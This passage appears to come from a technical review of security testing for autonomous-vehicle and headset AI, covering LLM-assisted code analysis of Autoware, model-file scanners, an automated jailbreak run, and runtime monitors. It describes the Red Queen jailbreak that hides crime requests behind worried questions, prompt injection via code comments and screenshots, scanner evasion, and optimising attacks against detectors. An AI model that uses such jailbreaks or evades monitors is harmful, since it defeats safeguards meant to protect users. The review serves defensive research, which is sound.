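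Precision is hard to interpret because the 46 locations aren't the only flaws in the code. A warning elsewhere may be correct, so Haque and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. But the figures may also be too high, because a warning within ten lines of a repair may describe a different problem. The locations are also uncertain. The researchers started with 61 and merged those close together, and they had only medium confidence in 44 of the 61. Precision would also be lower in everyday use, because ordinary code contains far fewer known flaws than these functions did.

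The researchers tried to confirm 187 of the models' warnings by fuzzing and confirmed none. Of the 187 test programs, 173 didn't compile, 13 ran for 15 minutes each without finding a fault, and one compiled too late to run, so the warnings may still be correct. About 18% of the warnings that the models assigned to a class fell into the six classes that static rules can't express, but nobody has checked whether those warnings are correct.

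Codestral with the taxonomy produced 2.2 warnings per function. At that rate, the 1,106 functions that the researchers tagged as safety-critical would yield about 2,400 warnings. At 15 minutes each, an engineer would need 600 hours to review them. Both models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more selective. A language model that reads untrusted code is also open to prompt injection. For instance, an attacker could add a comment instructing it to ignore a function.

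The researchers corrected two problems with CodeQL's set-up before the comparison, so neither explains its poor result. Its extra rules initially found nothing, although more than 1,200 functions in Autoware receive messages, because CodeQL stopped tracking untrusted data where the program opened a message. The researchers added a rule for that step. An existing CodeQL database also covered only nine of the 161 functions, so they rebuilt it to cover them all. A developer who missed either problem might have taken the lack of warnings as evidence that the code was safe.

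### Which weaknesses an attacker can reach

A weakness matters most if data from outside can reach it and the result can affect the vehicle's movement. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, August 2026) tries to identify such weaknesses throughout Autoware. Autoware consists of many programs that exchange messages through ROS 2, which may accept messages from a newly connected program unless the operator turns on optional security features. The paper assumes that an attacker could send such messages, take over one of the programs or manipulate a map, but it excludes adversarial examples and physical attacks on sensors.

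They found 482 possible routes from an outside input to a safety-relevant output. On one route, a package receives the regular signal from an external emergency-stop system and publishes the vehicle's emergency commands. These routes connect whole packages, so they don't prove that a particular value can travel from the input to the output.

Autoware also contained 2,274 checks on data. Of these, 1,789 tested whether a value was within a range, but only 22 tested whether data was too old and six tested whether a number was valid. Range checks can let NaN through, as in the steering example, so Autoware may not catch every NaN, although a few checks in the right places could be enough.

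The researchers then scored each decision in the code from 0 to 11. A decision scored higher if it received outside data, contained a check or was on a route to a safety-relevant output. The scoring left 740 places worth testing, including 361 in planning, 138 in control and 124 in perception. Only six of the 214 with the highest priority were in perception. These results are compatible with the CodeQL study, which counted programming errors. Sensor drivers contain many operations that can overflow, while planning and control contain more of the decisions that directly affect movement.

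Two language models wrote 2,960 small programs to test the 740 places by feeding unusual data to each one. They wrote half of the programs without the results of the static analysis.

| Stage | Test programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 2,960 | 100% |
| Compiled at the first attempt | 701 | 24% |
| Compiled after repairs | 1,575 | 53% |
| Ready to run with the fuzzer | 652 | 22% |
| Crashed | 37 | 1.3% |
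| Confirmed a weakness in Autoware | 0 | 0% |

All 37 crashes occurred in code that the language models had written. When a test program didn't compile because it couldn't find part of Autoware, the researchers returned the error message to the model. The model often replaced the missing part with a stub, a simple stand-in, so the program compiled but no longer tested Autoware.

The 615 programs that ran without crashing are therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. Each also ran for only one minute instead of the planned ten. The static analysis did help with writing the tests. With its results, gpt-oss wrote a program that compiled on the first attempt 64% of the time, compared with 24% without them. Haque and colleagues conclude that better prompts matter less than tools that connect a test to the real software and check that the test runs the intended function.

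### Model-file scanners

A pickle file can run commands while it loads, so a scanner has to examine it without loading it. The scanner reads the file's instructions and lists the functions they name. It then checks these against a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that run system commands, or an allowlist of the few functions that ordinary model files need. With an allowlist, the scanner rejects every function that isn't listed.

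Attackers can get past a blocklist by using an unlisted function that can call a dangerous one indirectly. Python's standard library has thousands of functions, and installed packages add more, so no blocklist can be complete. An allowlist is much harder to evade, but it rejects harmless models that use an unusual function, and users may then switch the protection off.

An attacker can also exploit differences in how the scanner and the loader read a file. A pickle's instructions run in order, so if a file has a command at the beginning and damaged data further on, the loader runs the command before it reports an error. If the scanner stops at the damaged data and treats the file as unreadable instead of dangerous, it may let the file through. The safest response is to reject any file the scanner can't fully read.

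These scanners inspect instructions, so they can't detect a backdoor in the weights. A traffic-sign model with a backdoor can have the same layers, file size and number format as a clean one, and differ only in its parameter values. If the download includes Python code, that code needs a separate check with an analyser such as Bandit.

### What could carry over to headsets

All five studies examined driving software or machine-learning libraries, so their detection rates are weak evidence about headsets. Developers usually write Unity applications in C#, which Flawfinder and Bandit don't analyse. Static analysis could still help find some of the integration flaws described earlier. In LLMR, the component that writes code took its instructions from a public text field, which any library in the application could change. A rule could report paths from public fields, treated as sources, to the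 model's instructions, treated as a sink.

The attack on XR-Objects is harder to write a rule for, because the false text reached the model as pixels in a screenshot. A rule could flag every application that sends a model pictures containing virtual objects, but it would also flag those with a good reason to do so, such as an application that answers questions about the virtual scene. A language model might tell these applications apart by their purpose, but in the earlier test on headset code, GPT-5 caught only six of 14 malicious cases.

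## What tools that test or monitor model behaviour detect

Static scanners can't detect that a model will misread a sign, because nothing in the code or the model file is wrong. Finding this kind of error requires running the model and checking its answers. Developers can do this before release with inputs they choose, or build a monitor into the product to check the model in use.

A tester knows what each picture shows, can repeat a test hundreds of times and can wait hours for the result. A monitor in a car receives each frame once, has no correct answer to compare its result with and must produce that result in a fraction of a second. It must also raise alarms on very few frames, because nearly all of them are harmless.

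### One automated red-teaming run

Automated red-teaming uses software to simulate attacks. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) describe an open-source framework for such tests. They released it in April 2026 and demonstrated it on nine openly available language models, using only text.

The run starts with a goal, here to make the model explain how to commit a crime. The researchers used a published jailbreak called Red Queen, in which the user hides that goal behind a worried question. In one example, a user posing as a teacher asks for help stopping students from forging passports. From 560 published conversations of this kind, they selected 25 that cover six crimes, including insurance fraud and drug smuggling.

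The software then generates the inputs. A fixed script often stops making sense when the tested model replies unexpectedly, so a small language model, Ministral 3 with 3 billion parameters, can rewrite each message after the first to fit the latest reply. The software sends the messages one at a time and records the final answer. Another instance of the same small model checks whether that answer contains harmful instructions.

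The attack succeeded in two of 25 conversations with Qwen 3.5 35B and three of 25 with Nemotron 3 Super 120B, according to the judge. These rates, 8% and 12%, are compatible with true rates of 2% to 25% for Qwen and 4% to 30% for Nemotron, so the test can't show which model is safer. AVISE's automatic report recommends at least 100 runs. Eight successes in 100 runs would narrow Qwen's range to about 4% to 15%.

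### How the judge can change the result

Lempinen and colleagues also read the answers themselves. The table shows how many attacks out of 25 succeeded according to their case-by-case log, both for conversations that the small model adapted and for fixed scripts.

| Model | Adapted, judge | Adapted, researchers | Fixed, judge | Fixed, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 21 | 21 | 9 | 7 |
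| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 17 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 10 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 10 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The judge agreed with the researchers on 92% of the adapted conversations, the figure in the paper's abstract, but on only 79% of the fixed scripts. Of the 225 answers to the fixed scripts, 19 were harmful, so a judge that labelled every answer harmless would have been right 92% of the time.

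The real judge wrongly flagged 44 of the 206 harmless answers to the fixed scripts, or 21%. At that rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail about five of 25 tests, as happened with Nemotron 3 Super. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the errors reversed the conclusion. The judge's counts make the fixed scripts look like the stronger attack, but the researchers found three times as many successes with the adapted scripts as with the fixed ones.

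Lempinen and colleagues had written the judge's instructions with the adapted conversations in mind. The fixed conversations often strayed from their intended course and produced answers that were harder to classify, such as advice on recognising a forged document, which may also help a forger.

The ranges above cover only chance, not mistakes by the judge. A tester who checks a sample by hand can correct for those mistakes with

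true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The judge flagged 26.7% of the fixed conversations and caught 84.2% of the harmful answers. The formula gives a corrected rate of (26.7 − 21.4)/(84.2 − 21.4), or 8.4%, less than a third of the uncorrected rate. The correction applies to a larger run only if the new conversations resemble the sample.

The same steps would work for a sign classifier, with altered pictures as inputs. Judging the results would be easier, because each picture has one correct label. But a test finds only the behaviour that its inputs trigger, which is why checking for a hidden backdoor like VillainNet's takes so much work.

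### Images, sound and sensors in widely used tools

Garak's *Reference Documentation* describes a scanner for language models, with probes that send attacks and detectors that examine the answers. Garak has two image probes, which are a full and a shortened version of the published FigStep jailbreak, and one sound probe. All three are marked inactive, so a user has to select them specifically. The detector for the image attack searches the answer for particular strings, so it may miss the same content in other words.

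PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft, can alter a prompt before sending it. A May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Converters* lists 82 ways to do this. Of these, 63 turn text into other text, seven edit images and five edit recordings. Some of the audio edits add echo or change speed or volume, so a tester could use them to repeat much of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. The user also has to set up a method of judging the answers. In one of Microsoft's examples, the result is "undetermined" because nobody had set one up.

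The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is closer to what a carmaker needs. It works with many kinds of model, including object detectors, trackers and speech recognisers. Its attacks include printed patches, and it can vary the rotation, brightness and zoom of a picture to find patterns that work in many views.

| Tool | Images | Sound | LiDAR or radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | One jailbreak method, inactive | One probe, inactive | None listed |
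| PyRIT | Edits to pictures, text written into pictures | Edits to recordings, generated speech | None listed |
| ART | Many attacks on classifiers and detectors | Attacks on speech recognition | None listed |

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for writing tests, also accepts images, audio and video, according to UK AISI's *Multimodal*. It is not a collection of attacks, so a carmaker could run all four tools without testing a roadside mirror, a false radar echo or a delay between two sensors. A headset maker would find no ready-made test for gaze data or virtual text in a screenshot. In both cases, engineers have to write these tests themselves.

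### Searching for dangerous situations in simulation

Developers connect driving software to a simulator to find out whether the car would brake, which a test of the sign classifier alone doesn't show. The simulator generates the sensor data and moves a virtual car according to the software's commands, so the test doesn't risk an accident.

A simulated test in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car might have five adjustable settings, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's starting point and the amount of rain. With 20 values for each setting, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations. At 30 seconds per run, one simulator would need about three years to test them all.

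A search reaches the dangerous cases sooner. The software runs a few random scenarios and gives each a danger score, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios, combines their settings, changes some of those settings at random and repeats the process. MOSAT, a method cited in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), uses this kind of search, called a genetic algorithm, to pursue several goals at once. DriveFuzz, which Zhang and colleagues cite in their review of sensor attacks, guides its search by driving quality, so an abrupt swerve can direct the search even if the car hits nothing.

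The tester also has to define a violation. Collisions, running red lights and lane departures are obvious candidates, but not every collision is the software's fault. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop even if it brakes at once at 8 m/s², so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead. A search that rewards every collision will produce many unavoidable ones like this unless the tester excludes them, as *Check Your Blind Spots* did.

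To measure an attack's effect, the tester runs each scenario twice, with and without the altered sign or false LiDAR points. If the car crashes both times, the attack isn't the cause.

Simulation may make an attack look more or less dangerous than it is on the road. A simulated camera may not reproduce glare, dirt or the colours of a cheap printer. *Cross-Modal Phantom* reports a success rate of 85.5% for false objects, but states that its experiment leaves out sensor noise, weather, changing light and the difficulty of synchronising two attacking devices. Success rates have often fallen in real tests, as they did when Guo and colleagues' patch was printed.

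### Asking a second model whether a sign is real

Some runtime checks examine the input itself. In February 2024, Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested whether multimodal models could detect fake traffic signs (*A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks*). They used an image generator to create 160 pictures of signs with the wrong shape, colour, text or pattern, which a conventional sign classifier still accepted as genuine with over 80% confidence. They then asked each multimodal model whether each picture showed a real sign.

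The four models (GPT-4V, Google Bard and two versions of LLaVA) correctly rejected the fakes 82.52% of the time on average, compared with 37.75% for four conventional networks. The comparison favours the multimodal models because the researchers kept only pictures that had fooled one of the conventional networks.

False alarms are a more serious problem. GPT-4V recognised only 79% of genuine signs as real, and the two LLaVA models recognised 70% and 73%. A driver who passed 60 genuine signs in an hour would get about 13 false warnings from GPT-4V.

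The check was also too slow. It worked reliably only within 7 metres of the sign, and GPT-4V took about 4.5 seconds per image, mostly because of the round trip to a server. At 50 km/h, a car covers more than 60 metres in that time, so it would pass the sign long before the warning arrived. Running LLaVA on a small computer suitable for a vehicle took five to ten minutes per image.

In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, the same group (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) later tested six vision-language models for reading the signs instead of checking them. Before extra training, none recognised more than 31% of German traffic signs. The researchers then trained the models on driving images and tried three published attacks: shadows on signs, dirt-like patches on the road and camouflage on cars. Accuracy fell by less than 8% on average, compared with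 33% to 74% for conventional networks.

However, other researchers had designed these attacks for conventional systems, so the result shows only that the attacks transfer poorly to vision-language models. An attack designed for those models could still work. GPT-4o often followed the readable text on CHAI's signs.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) uses language only during training, so that the car doesn't have to run a large model. A vision-language model describes each type of sign, for example as an octagonal red sign, and a text encoder turns the description into a vector. Training then pulls the small classifier's image vectors towards the vector for the correct sign.

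One study tested its own defence and nine others on four networks, two sets of traffic signs and three attacks. Only its own defence helped in every combination. Its largest gain on German signs was under the shadow attack, where one network's accuracy rose from 61% to 74%, which still leaves about one sign in four misread. Against printed patches, the same network improved only from 50% to 55%. Several common filters reduced accuracy. A median filter lowered that network's accuracy by 13 percentage points under the shadow attack and by five on unaltered signs.

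A model can also check its own answers, typically by answering again and looking for contradictions. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) reports such a self-check on descriptions of road scenes. The check raised only five false alarms, on about 1.6% of correct answers, but it caught only 57 of 690 errors (8%). These were ordinary mistakes that no attacker was trying to hide. The check was also too slow for time-critical control.

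### Agreement between sensors

Another check compares the sensors with each other. LiDAR data can expose a phantom object projected to fool the camera, but the check can detect only errors that the sensors don't share. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 3D-printed object whose shape hid it from both a camera and a LiDAR, and from every detector its designers tested that combined data from the two. Later researchers extended the idea to a single object that hides from camera, LiDAR and radar detectors at the same time.

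An attacker can also create a false object for each sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* proposes using an infrared laser for the camera and injected points for the LiDAR. The injected points fooled PointPillars, a LiDAR-only detector, with an 85.5% success rate. The paper argues analytically that the two false objects would also pass the agreement check, but nobody has yet measured how often the complete attack would work.

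### Consistency over time

A monitor can also check whether an object moves in a physically possible way. If a car's measured position jumps by 3 metres between consecutive frames at 30 frames a second, its apparent speed is 90 metres per second, or 324 km/h. The monitor can reject that measurement without knowing how an attacker produced it.

Zhang and colleagues cite several methods of this kind. ADoPT checks individual LiDAR points from one moment to the next, and PhyScout checks consistency across space and time. SAVIOR uses physical invariants, which are relationships that must hold between a vehicle's commands and its movement. For example, a car that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² can't slow by more than 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, so a sensor reading that shows a larger drop must be wrong.

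An attacker can avoid these checks by moving a false object slowly and smoothly, as they would to fool a tracker. Strict limits also cause false alarms because real objects, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, sometimes appear suddenly with no history in the sensor data. A monitor that suppressed such a detection would be more dangerous than no monitor.

### What a 0.1% false-alarm rate means

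A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, the monitor would raise 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds.

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the chance of a false alarm in each frame is p and frames are independent, the expected number of false warnings per hour is about

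108,000 × pᵏ,

where k is the number of consecutive alarms required. The table assumes that the monitor detects an attack in 90% of frames, again independently, and that the car travels at 20 metres per second.

| Alarms required | False warnings per hour | Extra delay | Distance travelled | Attack detected at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | None | None | 90% |
| 2 | 0.108 (one in 9 hours) | 0.03 s | 0.7 m | 81% |
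| 3 | 0.000108 (one in 9,300 hours) | 0.07 s | 1.3 m | 73% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.3 s | 6 m | 35% |

If false alarms were independent, requiring three of them before a warning would seem an excellent compromise, although a million cars each driving an hour a day would still produce 108 false warnings a day in total. But real false alarms aren't independent, because a faded sign that confuses the monitor will probably do so in every frame until the car has passed it.

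If false alarms come in one-second bursts of 30 frames, the same 108 alarms an hour form 3.6 bursts. Requiring three or even ten alarms in a row would remove none of these bursts and would only delay the warning. To remove them, the monitor would have to wait for more than a second, during which the car travels over 20 metres. Developers therefore need to measure false warnings per hour of driving, because the rate per frame doesn't show how false alarms cluster.

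### Attackers who know the defence

The detection rates above come from attacks that took no account of the detector. An attacker who has a copy of it can include it in the optimisation and look for the pattern that minimises

error(model's output, attacker's chosen output) + c × detector's alarm score,

where c sets how much the attacker values staying undetected. The filters for multimodal models described earlier are open to the same approach.

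An attacker without access to the detector's internals can use trial and error. If a detector catches 90% of patterns and the attacker can test 50 independent ones on a car of the same model, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The attacker then uses only that pattern in the real attack. A 90% detection rate against known attacks is therefore a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can test patterns beforehand.

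Recent defence studies rarely test against attacks designed for the defence itself. In their 2026 study of traffic signs, MohajerAnsari and colleagues built the attack images on two other networks and used the same images against every defence, so an attack designed for the improved classifier might reduce its accuracy further. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a newer proposal, detects attacks from the way these models respond to an image. It may have the same weakness, because an attacker can optimise an image for those responses too.

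### Limits on permitted actions

A limit on what the car may do doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so it also works against undetected attacks. It is difficult to choose a limit that doesn't block necessary manoeuvres.

Suppose a car may brake at only 3 m/s² when its camera alone detects an obstacle, and at 8 m/s² when the radar confirms it. A projected phantom then causes a moderate slowdown instead of an emergency stop. The stopping distance is

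v² / (2 × a),

where v is the speed and a the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, full braking takes 25 metres and limited braking takes 67. If the obstacle is a real pedestrian whom the radar has missed, the car needs an extra 42 metres to stop.

The right limit depends on how often each sensor is wrong without an attack and how often someone will attack a sensor. A manufacturer can measure only the first. If it expects few attacks, it will probably choose full braking whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, and accept that an attacker with a projector can stop its cars.
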